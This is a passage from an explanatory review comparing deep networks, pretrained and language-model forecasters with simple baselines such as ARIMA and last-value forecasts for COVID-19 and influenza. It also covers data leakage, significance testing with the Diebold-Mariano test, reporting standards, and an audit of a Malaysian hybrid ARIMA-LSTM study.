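The scoring also favoured the LSTM. Wang and colleagues trained it on seven-day averages and scored every model against seven-day averages, whereas the hub teams had forecast unsmoothed daily counts. A hub model that correctly predicted a weekend dip would have scored worse for it. Wang and colleagues also dropped an input based on Google searches after seeing that it helped in only some of the evaluation weeks, so the test period influenced the design. They gave no simpler model the same inputs, so a regression or boosted trees might have done as well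 with them.

### Policies and variants described in words

A language model can read information that is hard to express as a time series. Du, Zhao and colleagues presented PandemicLLM in *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (2025). It forecasts whether COVID-19 admissions in a US state will rise or fall. The preprint, *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (2024), gives the details.

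For each state and week, the researchers wrote a prompt of about 300 words describing the state's population and health system, current restrictions, circulating variants, and recent trends in cases, admissions and vaccination. A gated recurrent unit network converted the recent admission rates into a form the language model could use. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's language model LLaMA 2 to choose one of five categories, from "substantial decrease" to "substantial increase", for one and three weeks ahead.

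The test covered 50 states over 16 weeks, from September 2022 to January 2023. The version with 13 billion weights chose the right category 56% of the time one week ahead and 46% of the time three weeks ahead. A version about half that size did almost as well, with 55% and 45%. Most states had a decline in early autumn and a rise from November, so the 800 state-weeks contain far fewer than 800 independent tests. The published version of the paper extends the test to 19 months and reports better performance than existing models.

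The preprint compared PandemicLLM with ARIMA, an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM, a gated recurrent unit network and a rule based on the latest mix of categories across states. The four trained models received only numbers, with no information on policies or variants. If PandemicLLM beat them, the reason could be the extra information rather than the language model. Researchers could check this by giving boosted trees the share of each variant and a score for the strictness of each policy. The recurrent network inside PandemicLLM raised accuracy by 17% to 24%, so part of its success came from an ordinary time-series model.

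A category is also less useful than a count. A rise from 300 admissions to 450 and a rise from 300 to 900 could both be "substantial", but a hospital would prepare for them differently. *EpiEvolve* (2026), which uses language-model agents for the same kind of task, acknowledges that classifying trends is not a full forecasting task. Because PandemicLLM predicts categories, it also can't be compared directly with hub models on WIS.

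### One week ahead and four weeks ahead

Alongside their 17 deep networks, Jafari and colleagues ran ARIMA on influenza-like illness. Here are the mean squared errors for ARIMA and some networks without pretraining:

| Model | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 0.558 | 1.163 | 1.981 |
| LSTM, one week at a time | 0.121 | 0.358 | 0.605 | 0.829 |
| LSTM, all four weeks at once | 0.145 | 0.350 | 0.564 | 0.735 |
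| PatchTST | 0.129 | 0.355 | 0.548 | 0.722 |

ARIMA's one-week-ahead forecasts beat those of 15 of the 25 network versions, including several pretrained ones. Its four-week-ahead forecasts were the worst of all, barely better than predicting the long-run average.

Part of that gap may come from the choice of baseline, because a plain ARIMA model has no term for the time of year. Seasonal ARIMA, or a forecast that repeats the value from the same week last year, would have been a harder test at four weeks.

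The two LSTMs differ only in how they forecast. The first predicts one week ahead and uses that prediction as input for the next, so its errors accumulate. It was more accurate than the second at one week ahead and less accurate at three and four. So when a comparison uses one strategy for the network and another for the simple model, part of the difference in accuracy comes from the strategy.

For COVID-19, the effect of the forecast horizon is less consistent. During Delta, Wang and colleagues' LSTM had most of its advantage over the hub ensemble in the first two weeks of the forecast. During Omicron, its lead grew from 15 admissions per state on day 2 to 64 on day 23. By contrast, the transformer for state admissions in spring 2021 did worse than a naive forecast three and four weeks ahead.

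Dudley and colleagues report that Mantis's raw error eight weeks ahead was lower than the median hub model's at four. This is more informative than their claim that Mantis had a lower relative error at eight weeks than any hub model had at four. Relative error is measured against a last-value forecast, which gets worse further ahead, so a lower relative error at eight weeks does not necessarily mean a smaller error.

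### Growth, peak and decline

Komodromos and colleagues divided their first test period into 107 days of waves and 75 other days. The table gives mean absolute errors in cases per day:

| Method | Training data | Wave | Other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | – | 636 | 173 |
| ARIMA | Cyprus | 609 | 187 |
| XGBoost | Cyprus | 688 | 137 |
| XGBoost | 46 countries | 512 | 146 |
| Transformer | Cyprus | 716 | 160 |
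| Transformer | 46 countries | 535 | 133 |

When trained on Cyprus alone, both machine-learning models did better on quiet days than a forecast that repeats the last value, but they did worse during waves, when good forecasts matter most. Both beat that forecast during waves when trained on pooled data from several countries, presumably because the other countries supplied more examples of how waves develop. XGBoost still had a slightly lower error than the transformer during waves, and the transformer did slightly better on quiet days. One model's wave error varied by 115 cases a day across 15 runs, so neither difference is good evidence that one model is better.

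In the Omicron wave, Wang and colleagues' LSTM did best around the peak. The hub ensemble's WIS was 26 points higher (worse), and about 70% of the difference came from the ensemble predicting too many admissions. Most of the rest came from its wider intervals. The penalties for predicting too few were almost the same, 24.4 for the LSTM and 24.1 for the ensemble. The ensemble was more accurate on two forecast dates in December, while admissions were rising. So the LSTM was better at predicting that the wave would turn, but no better at predicting how fast it would grow. This evidence comes from a single wave, which almost every state had within a few weeks.

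### How a pretrained forecasting model works

Pretraining takes pooling much further, because developers first collect a large set of time series. Lag-Llama's set covers energy, transport, economics, the environment, air quality and cloud computing, according to *Zero-shot traffic flow prediction with foundation models*. Chronos's developers used public datasets and artificial series.

To put series of very different sizes into a common form, Chronos divides each value by the average size of the values in its input and assigns the result to one of a fixed set of bins. The eight weeks of invented admissions average 181.25, so the latest count of 300 becomes 1.655. If the bins are 0.01 wide, it falls in the bin from 1.65 to 1.66. Chronos then treats each bin as a word and the series as a sentence.

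During training, the network receives the start of a sequence and assigns a probability to each possible next bin. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the bin that came next. After millions of examples, the weights encode general patterns, such as cycles or fading trends.

To forecast admissions, a user gives the network the eight counts without refitting its weights, which developers call zero-shot forecasting. The network draws a bin for week 9 according to its probabilities. If it draws the bin from 1.80 to 1.81, multiplying the midpoint by 181.25 gives 327 admissions. The network then adds this bin to its input, draws one for week 10, and continues to week 12. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible futures, from which the user can calculate the 23 quantiles.

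Other designs keep the numbers as they are. PatchTST cuts a series into short segments, or patches, and applies attention to them. With four-week patches, the example would split into (120, 100, 110, 140) and (180, 230, 270, 300). *From Tables to Time* (Hoo, 2025) describes TabPFN-TS, which treats a series as a table and predicts the missing rows. The underlying model was trained on artificial tables.

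Users can also fine-tune a pretrained model by continuing its training on the series they want to forecast. Some models need this. In Jafari and colleagues' one-week test, fine-tuning reduced the squared error of Time-LLM, which feeds numbers into an existing language model, from 10.43 to 0.34. Chronos had errors of 0.15 to 0.20 without fine-tuning.

### How much does pretraining add?

Jafari and colleagues pretrained the same networks on different data before training them on influenza-like illness. These are the average squared errors for one to four weeks ahead:

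| Pretraining data | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.439 | 0.471 |
| Influenza admissions | 0.412 | 0.422 |
| M4, about 100,000 varied series | 0.415 | 0.443 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.419 | 0.490 |
| Road traffic | 0.422 | 0.465 |

Pretraining on the best dataset cut the error by 6% for PatchTST and 10% for iTransformer. Pretraining on COVID-19 deaths made iTransformer worse, and road traffic data helped PatchTST almost as much as COVID-19 data did. Without any pretraining, refitting PatchTST every ten steps instead of every 200 reduced its error to 0.422.

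They conclude that pretraining helps most three to four weeks ahead. This is true of the absolute reduction in error, partly because errors are larger at those horizons. The percentage reduction from pretraining on admissions was largest at two weeks for PatchTST (4%, 7%, 6% and 6% at one to four weeks) and at one week for iTransformer (15%, 11%, 9% and 10%).

Models based on language-model designs did worse than most of the others. The best version of Chronos had an average error of 0.683 and Time-LLM had 0.724, compared with 0.449 for an LSTM without pretraining. Jafari and colleagues argue that turning numbers into words loses information about size and slope. That may be right, but the comparison does not isolate this effect. They list Chronos as not fine-tuned in their one-week test, while the LSTM had trained on influenza data, so part of the gap between those two models may come from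 that training.

Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues were more positive about pretrained models in *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation* (2025). They tested TabPFN-TS, TimeGPT, TimesFM, Lag-Llama and Chronos on diseases including influenza-like illness, RSV, chickenpox, dengue and COVID-19. The tasks included forecasting four weeks ahead, forecasting several seasons and estimating when an epidemic would peak. Their preprint, *Foundation time series models for forecasting and policy evaluation*, describes the models as "possibly outperforming" traditional ones where data are limited, while the workshop version says without qualification that they outperformed established models on limited and irregular data. Several of these diseases are seasonal, so success on them may not carry over to COVID-19.

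Other results depend on which pretrained model researchers chose. *Zero-shot forecasting of epidemics* found that TimeGPT and TiRex generalised best across 11 datasets on three diseases. Dudley and colleagues tried Chronos and TimePFN, found neither competitive and left them out of the results. Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos, ranked first in *EpiCastBench*. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) reports that a model pretrained for epidemics had lower errors than general-purpose models on 17 diseases in the United States, even without refitting.

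### Had the model already seen the epidemic?

COVID-19 counts from 2020 to 2022 are public, so a training set assembled later may include them. Suppose a network was pretrained on Texan hospital admissions up to 2023, and a researcher uses it to forecast from 20 December 2021. If it has memorised enough to recognise the curve, it can reproduce the Omicron wave that followed. ARIMA can't do this, because it learns only from the data the researcher gives it. This contamination therefore favours the pretrained model, and splitting the researcher's own data by date doesn't prevent it.

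The safest test uses only weeks after the training data end, ideally with forecasts submitted in real time. But COVID-19's largest waves are in the past, so a model trained on data up to 2025 cannot be tested cleanly on Omicron. Researchers would have to train a new copy without any data from after November 2021, including related series such as deaths and cases in other countries.

Mantis and TabPFN-TS were trained on artificial data, so they can't have memorised any real curve. But Dudley and colleagues built Mantis's simulator after the pandemic, and designed it to cover patterns ranging from seasonal influenza to "COVID-like pandemic dynamics". Someone building it in January 2020 would not have known to include waves like those. The test shows that a network trained on simulations can forecast COVID-19, but not that this one would have been available when the pandemic began.

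Jafari and colleagues say their data handling avoids leakage, but they give no cut-off for the pretraining series, and the COVID-19 deaths run to early 2025. The admissions data cover roughly the latest three seasons. If those data include the test weeks, the network may have trained on admissions from the winter it then had to forecast. That could explain some of the benefit of pretraining on admissions, but not the benefit of pretraining on M4 or road traffic data.

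Language models raise the same problem in a different form, because their pretraining text may include news about the epidemic. PandemicLLM's 16-week test began in September 2022, the month Meta gives as the cut-off for LLaMA 2's pretraining text, so serious contamination of the preprint's test is unlikely. A newer language model tested on the same weeks would need more scrutiny.

If developers do not publish a pretrained model's training data, researchers can still look for signs of contamination by comparing the model's lead over a simple baseline before and after its training cut-off. Suppose its relative WIS is 0.70 on waves before the cut-off and 0.95 on waves after it. The model may have memorised the older waves, but the newer ones may also have been harder to improve on. A second pretrained model with a later cut-off would help to separate these explanations, because its lead should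 last longer if memorisation is the cause.

### How strong is the evidence for each condition?

| Condition | Evidence for a deep-network advantage | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Data from many places | The transformer in Cyprus beat the best simple method only after pooling | Moderate against classical models fitted to one country; none against pooled XGBoost |
| Simulated epidemics | Mantis roughly matched the hub ensemble on US deaths | Moderate; retrospective, and no simpler model had the same training |
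| A short history of one series | An LSTM lost to the last value on five of seven tasks | Fairly strong evidence against larger networks |
| Admissions in connected states | Removing them raised an LSTM's error by 20% | Weak; one wave, and no simpler model had the same input |
| Text on policies and variants | PandemicLLM reports better results than existing models | Weak; the preprint's trained rivals had only numbers |
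| Three to four weeks ahead | Networks far ahead of ARIMA on influenza, mixed results on COVID-19 | Moderate for influenza, weak for COVID-19 |
| Rapid growth | No consistent advantage in Cyprus or during Omicron | None |
| Peak and early decline | An LSTM overshot less than the hub ensemble during Omicron | Weak; one wave, probably with corrected data |
| Pretraining | 6% to 10% less squared error than the same network without it | Moderate for influenza; weak for COVID-19 because of possible contamination |

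## What does a fair comparison require in public health?

Much of the evidence for deep networks in COVID-19 forecasting is weak because the simpler models had less data, the test covered one wave, or the counts included later corrections. Researchers can avoid these problems, mostly through decisions they make before running any model. Suppose a team wants to know whether an LSTM forecasts weekly hospital admissions in US states better than simpler methods.

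### Decisions before the first model runs

The team first chooses the target, the horizons, the score and the one comparison that will decide the result, and publishes this dated plan. Three horizons, two scores and four rival methods give 24 comparisons, and the LSTM could win some by luck. The team can still report all 24 if readers know which one it named in advance. The organisers of the German and Polish study published such a plan before the first forecasts arrived.

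The forecast horizon should depend on the decision the forecast is meant to inform, such as surge staffing, which CDC gives as one use of admissions forecasts. If a hospital needs two weeks to hire temporary nurses, even a perfect forecast for next week comes too late.

A fair comparison also requires rebuilding the data as they stood at each forecast origin, because later corrections alone can produce a gain of 11%. The archive must give every count two dates, the week it describes and the day on which that version was current. In an example from the guide to forecasting software by ACCIDDA, the Atlantic Coast Center for Infectious Disease Dynamics and Analytics, New York's admissions for the week ending 8 August 2020 are 517 in the versions of both 17 and 24 November 2024. A four-year-old count has usually stopped changing, but last week's count may differ between versions. To forecast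 from 24 November, a program should read only the version of that date.

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk point to two resources. One is an open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators, which Reinhart and colleagues described in 2021. The other is EpiBenchmark (2026), a tool from ACCIDDA that downloads and freezes data vintages so different researchers can score forecasts against identical data. It is at version 0.0.1, too new to rely on as an established standard. Where no archive exists, a team can start saving a copy of the data every week, or at least check how much its results change when it lowers the latest counts by a typical reporting shortfall.

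The plan should also state which release of the data counts as the truth and how to treat anomalous weeks. When a later release changed a week's count by more than 5%, Sherratt and colleagues dropped forecasts from that week and the next. This avoids judging a model on faulty numbers, but agencies have to plan in those weeks too. In the American 2024/25 season, later corrections changed the last available count by more than 5% in 60% of state-weeks, so a similar rule could discard most of the season. Reporting scores both with and without the anomalous weeks would be better.

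### Baselines, inputs and tuning

For state admissions, a reasonable set of comparators would be:

- a last-value forecast with a range based on past changes, because it is hard to beat one week ahead
- exponential smoothing with a damped trend, because it can follow a wave that is slowing
- gradient boosting trained on all states, because it can learn from the same data as the LSTM
- the hub ensemble, because agencies already have it

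Only the third comparator, the boosted trees, can show whether the network itself helps. To make that comparison fair, the team gives the trees every input the LSTM receives, including any mobility or wastewater data. Comparing the LSTM with the hub ensemble serves a more practical purpose, which is to show whether an agency would gain anything by switching.

A fair comparison also requires a similar chance of finding good settings for each method. If a team tries 50 random combinations of settings, there is a 92% chance that at least one is among the best 5% of all combinations, compared with 23% for five tries. A team that tries 50 versions of its LSTM and five versions of the boosted trees has therefore favoured the LSTM. Fifty LSTMs take far more computing time than 50 sets of trees, so a team can equalise the number of tries or the computing time, but not both. Either choice is defensible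 if the team states it.

### Several waves and several training runs

The CDC's hospital admissions data start in August 2020, so the team could choose all settings on data up to the summer of 2022 and test on the following four winters. It would forecast every week and refit all methods on the same schedule, or explain why one needs a different schedule. It would exclude the months in 2024 when hospitals did not have to report. Four winters include only a handful of waves, but using them would prevent a single peak from deciding the result.

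A neural network starts from random weights, so a fair comparison requires training it repeatedly, say ten times at each forecast origin. The team can report the average score and its spread, or use the median of the ten forecasts as the official one, but it must choose before seeing the scores.

The team computes the WIS for each forecast and checks the coverage of its intervals. Bracher and colleagues recommend also looking at each horizon separately, because scores for distant weeks vary more and can dominate an overall average. Otherwise, an LSTM that scores best only at four weeks ahead might appear best at every horizon.

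### Is the difference larger than chance would produce?

Suppose that over 52 weeks the LSTM's mean WIS is 4 patients lower than that of the boosted trees. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the usual test for such a difference in 1995. Let $d_t$ be the difference between the two models' scores in week $t$, $\bar d$ its average over $n$ weeks, and $h$ the horizon in weeks. The test statistic is

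$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j\Big)}}$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the weekly differences, and $\hat\gamma_j$ is their covariance with the differences $j$ weeks earlier. If the models are equally accurate, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

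The covariances matter because the same unexpected events can cause errors in forecasts from neighbouring weeks. Four-week forecasts made on 1 and 8 November both cover the three weeks from 8 to 29 November. If a new variant arrives on 10 November, both will probably be wrong in the same direction.

Suppose the weekly differences in the example have a standard deviation of 12. If they were independent, the statistic would be $4/(12/\sqrt{52})=2.40$, with a p-value of 0.02. If their correlations at lags of one, two and three weeks are instead 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the variance in the denominator is multiplied by $1+2(0.6+0.4+0.2)=3.4$. The 52 weeks then contain about as much information as 15 independent ones, so the statistic drops to 1.30 and the p-value rises to 0.19.

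States add less evidence than their number suggests, for a similar reason. If the score differences of $m$ states have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent states. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.3, that is 3.2. Treating 50 states and 52 weeks as 2,600 separate observations would make almost any difference look significant. Lopez and colleagues found this kind of dependence in American case forecasts. The hub ensemble's relative WIS had a Moran's I of 0.36, a measure that is near zero when neighbouring places are no more alike than distant ones.

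According to Bracher and colleagues, the test has no widely accepted extension to several places or horizons at once. The simplest remedy is to average the scores over states and test the resulting weekly series, as in the example, but this hides where a model did well. *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts* (2018) keeps that detail by testing each weather station separately. However, 50 separate tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average if the models were equally good, so researchers need to correct for the number of tests.

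When the series is short, the estimated variance in the denominator can also be negative. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this can happen often when forecasts are made several steps ahead. For instance, if $\hat\gamma_0$ is 100 and the three covariances are −30, −20 and −10, the term in brackets is −20, which has no real square root. The paper examines alternatives that guarantee a positive estimate.

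A result that is not significant does not prove that two models are equally good. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) shows that the test for equal accuracy becomes less able to detect real differences as dependence grows, and warns about comparisons with naive benchmarks in particular. A last-value forecast stays too low throughout a long rise, so its errors are strongly correlated. The test may therefore miss a real improvement over this baseline, which every paper should include.

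More training runs don't make up for testing on too few seasons. *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026) trained an influenza network from ten random starts and compared it with three rivals, using a version of the Diebold-Mariano test that allows for correlated errors. Only one of the three differences was significant. If a network beat its rival in all ten runs, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.002, but all ten runs would have forecast the same weeks. The result would show that the network's lead in those weeks didn't depend on a lucky start, but would be little evidence that it would lead again the next winter.

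*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) argues that comparing errors without a formal test can usefully guide the choice of a model if the forecasts were truly prospective and the researchers made no other comparisons. An agency has to choose a model regardless, and the one with the lower error is a sensible choice even at a p-value of 0.19, but a paper that claims a method is superior needs stronger evidence.

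### What the paper should report

The last step is to publish the forecasts, the code and a full description of the test. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) provide a 19-item checklist called EPIFORGE 2020 in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. They invited 69 specialists, of whom 46 voted in rounds on what a forecasting paper should contain.

Item 12 recommends comparing a forecast with a benchmark where possible and justifying the choice. Its examples of simple benchmarks are autoregression and seasonal averages. If published models for the same target have already clearly improved on simpler ones, new studies should compare against those models as far as possible. For American admissions, this is a good argument for including the hub ensemble. The item also lists Diebold-Mariano tests as optional. A new disease may have no ready benchmark,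 as the item notes, but a last-value forecast needs only one count.

Reporting several other items would expose hidden flaws. Researchers should state whether they forecast in real time or retrospectively (item 4), how many models they considered at each stage of validation (item 10), and why they chose the horizon (item 13). They should also explain the uncertainty of their forecasts (item 14) and time-stamp published forecasts (item 16). Lopez and colleagues cite a review in which half of published COVID-19 models gave no probabilistic predictions and about a quarter had no performance evaluation.

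EPIFORGE is a reporting standard, and Pollett and colleagues stress that it does not advise scientists on how to forecast. A paper could fulfil item 12 by comparing a carefully tuned network with a poor benchmark and giving a reason for choosing that benchmark. None of the 19 items specifically covers the vintage of the input data, equal tuning or repeated training runs, so the checklist works best alongside a plan that covers them.

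### Forecast hub or retrospective test?

Bracher and Funk think researchers who want to compare a method with hub models should do so prospectively, in a hub. Entry is usually easy. The European hub placed no restrictions on who could take part, and gave teams up to two days to submit after each week's data were complete.

But comparing models through a hub is slow. In the example above, with a true difference of 4 patients, the team would need about 240 weekly rounds, or more than four and a half years, to have an 80% chance of a significant result. For a difference twice as large, 60 rounds would be enough. Few teams leave a model unchanged for that long, and data from a quiet year give little evidence of how a model performs in surges.

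Researchers can run a retrospective test in a few days and cover hundreds of forecast dates, including some during the Delta and Omicron waves. But even if each forecast uses the data exactly as they stood on its date, someone who has seen Omicron may choose a model that allows for very steep growth without looking at the test data.

Retrospective and live tests work better together. The team could run its retrospective comparison, freeze the code, and then submit forecasts from both the LSTM and the boosted trees to a hub for at least one season. Submitting both models separates the effect of the network from the effect of the team's data work. If the LSTM had a 15% lead on past data and none in live use, leakage or overfitting would be a plausible explanation, although one season could also differ by chance.

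### What health agencies need besides a low average error

Calibration matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (Christen, Ombajo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 143 people from 46 countries, with follow-up interviews. One policymaker described the issue as "more about a binary decision", such as whether to order more tests. Suppose opening an extra ward costs 1 unit and a bed shortage costs 5. To minimize its expected cost, a hospital should open the ward if the chance of a shortage exceeds 20%. A model with a slightly lower average error but intervals that are too narrow might put that chance at 5% when it is 25%, and the hospital would wrongly keep the ward closed.

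Christen and colleagues found that showing uncertainty explicitly increased confidence in forecasts for 18 of 25 respondents in high-income countries but only 3 of 13 in low-income ones. Both groups were small and recruited largely through professional networks. The forecast still needs to be calibrated, even if an adviser translates it into "probably twice as bad as last week".

Researchers also need to score turning points separately. In the survey, 64% of respondents said the epidemic peak was among the metrics communicated to them, but hubs mostly score individual weeks. Lopez and colleagues used estimates of the reproduction number to label each week as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir, and compared forecast skill across these phases. Such a breakdown is useful if researchers report both false alarms and missed rises.

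Smaller jurisdictions were harder to forecast for most teams in the study by Lopez and colleagues, as measured by relative WIS. LANL-GrowthRate beat the last-value baseline for states but did worse than it in smaller counties, while the hub ensemble performed about equally well at every scale. An official in Iceland told Christen and colleagues that the country's daily numbers looked "like a sawtooth". Pooling counties gives a model more data, but local staff then get a forecast for an area they don't manage. Crouch, Allen and colleagues (2025) heard this complaint when they interviewed 23 people from state and local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington for *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*. A fair comparison reports scores by population size, so that a county can see whether the model works for places of its size.

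Data sometimes arrive late or not at all. One county in the interviews still received its disease reports through a digital fax portal, and a policymaker in Madagascar blamed forecasting problems on late data. If a model needs five data sources and each independently arrives on time in 95% of weeks, all five arrive on time in only 77% of weeks. Researchers can test how late data affect a model by deleting the newest one or two weeks of an input at randomly chosen forecast dates and scoring the forecasts again. ARIMA needs only one series, but a network with many inputs should have a fallback for the weeks when one is missing.

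Staff time may limit which methods a health department can use, however accurate they are. A state official told Crouch and colleagues that a small county's health department might amount to "half an FTE of a public health nurse", or half of one full-time job. Such a department can't retrain a network every week or work out why its forecast suddenly doubled. A comparison should therefore report how long each method takes to run, how often it failed to produce a forecast and how much manual correction it needed. These demands matter much less if a central team runs the model for everyone, as CDC does with its ensemble.

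### An audit of a hybrid model in Malaysia

In *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) forecast daily cases, recoveries and deaths in Malaysia. They fitted ARIMA, trained an LSTM on its errors, and added the two forecasts together. They concluded that this hybrid outperforms both of its parts and recommended that health agencies consider such models.

| Step | What the paper reports |
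|---|---|
| Plan fixed in advance | Three targets and seven error measures, with no mention of a prior plan |
| Data vintages | Official daily figures, with no mention of later corrections |
| Baselines | ARIMA, but no last-value forecast |
| Inputs and tuning | Past counts for every model; several settings tried for each |
| Rolling origins, several waves | One split, with a 39-day test period in August and September 2021 |
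| Repeated training | Not mentioned |
| Full distributions | Single numbers only |
| Significance | Diebold-Mariano tests |
| Code | Public |

Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that a single split is a weakness and suggest walk-forward validation for future work. They deserve credit for publishing their code and for reporting tests that mostly went against the hybrid. These are the root mean squared errors:

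| Target | ARIMA | LSTM | Hybrid | Hybrid compared with ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,602.8 | 1,831.0 | 1,581.6 | −1.3% |
| Recoveries | 1,993.6 | 2,877.6 | 1,993.3 | −0.01% |
| Deaths | 60.1 | 155.9 | 59.4 | −1.1% |

The hybrid's lead over ARIMA is very small. For deaths, ARIMA did better on two other measures, with a mean absolute error of 43.6 against the hybrid's 45.1 and a percentage error of 14.4% against 15.3%. According to the discussion, the LSTM significantly outperformed ARIMA, but in the results ARIMA did better than the LSTM for all three targets. The discussion also lists percentage errors of 10.58% and 2.626% for the hybrid, which match none of the results tables.

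ARIMA may have had an unfair advantage, because Mahmud and colleagues apparently used the test period to choose its settings. They fitted it to 219 days, exactly the length of the training and validation periods combined, and chose the version with the lowest errors. The errors they report for the chosen versions are identical to the final test results. Choosing the settings this way would help the hybrid as well.

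The LSTM also seems to have been tested on different days from ARIMA and the hybrid. Dividing a model's mean squared error by $1-R^2$ gives the variance of the outcomes it was tested on. For deaths, this is about 6,668 for both ARIMA and the hybrid but 7,157 for the LSTM, probably because the LSTM needed ten days of input and its test therefore began ten days later. If so, ARIMA's error on the remaining 29 days could be at most 16% higher than reported. That would make it at most 70 for deaths and 2,312 for recoveries, both still well below the LSTM's errors. For cases, the limit is 1,859, so the LSTM might have been slightly more accurate.

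The paper has no explicit last-value baseline, but its ARIMA model for deaths is close to one. The model takes differences three times, and its two moving-average coefficients, −1.9974 and 0.9996, almost exactly cancel two of those rounds, leaving nearly a random walk. The LSTM therefore had more than twice the error of a method very similar to repeating the last value.

The only significant result was for deaths, where the hybrid beat ARIMA (statistic 3.11, p = 0.0209). That p-value fits a test on only seven days, presumably 12 to 18 September, for which the paper also plots forecasts. The plotted ARIMA forecasts were about 225 deaths a day, but Malaysia reported 592, 292 and 463 on three of those days. The squared errors for those three days add up to more than ARIMA's reported total for the whole 39-day test, so the plotted forecasts must differ from those in the results table, perhaps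 because they were made further in advance.

The hybrid, at 365 to 410 deaths a day, was clearly closer that week. But this was only one week, with seven closely related errors, and comparing three models on three targets allows nine such tests. Even if no model were better than another, nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

The results show only that, in one short test in Malaysia, an LSTM alone predicted deaths and recoveries less accurately than ARIMA did, and that adding an LSTM to ARIMA changed the average error very little.
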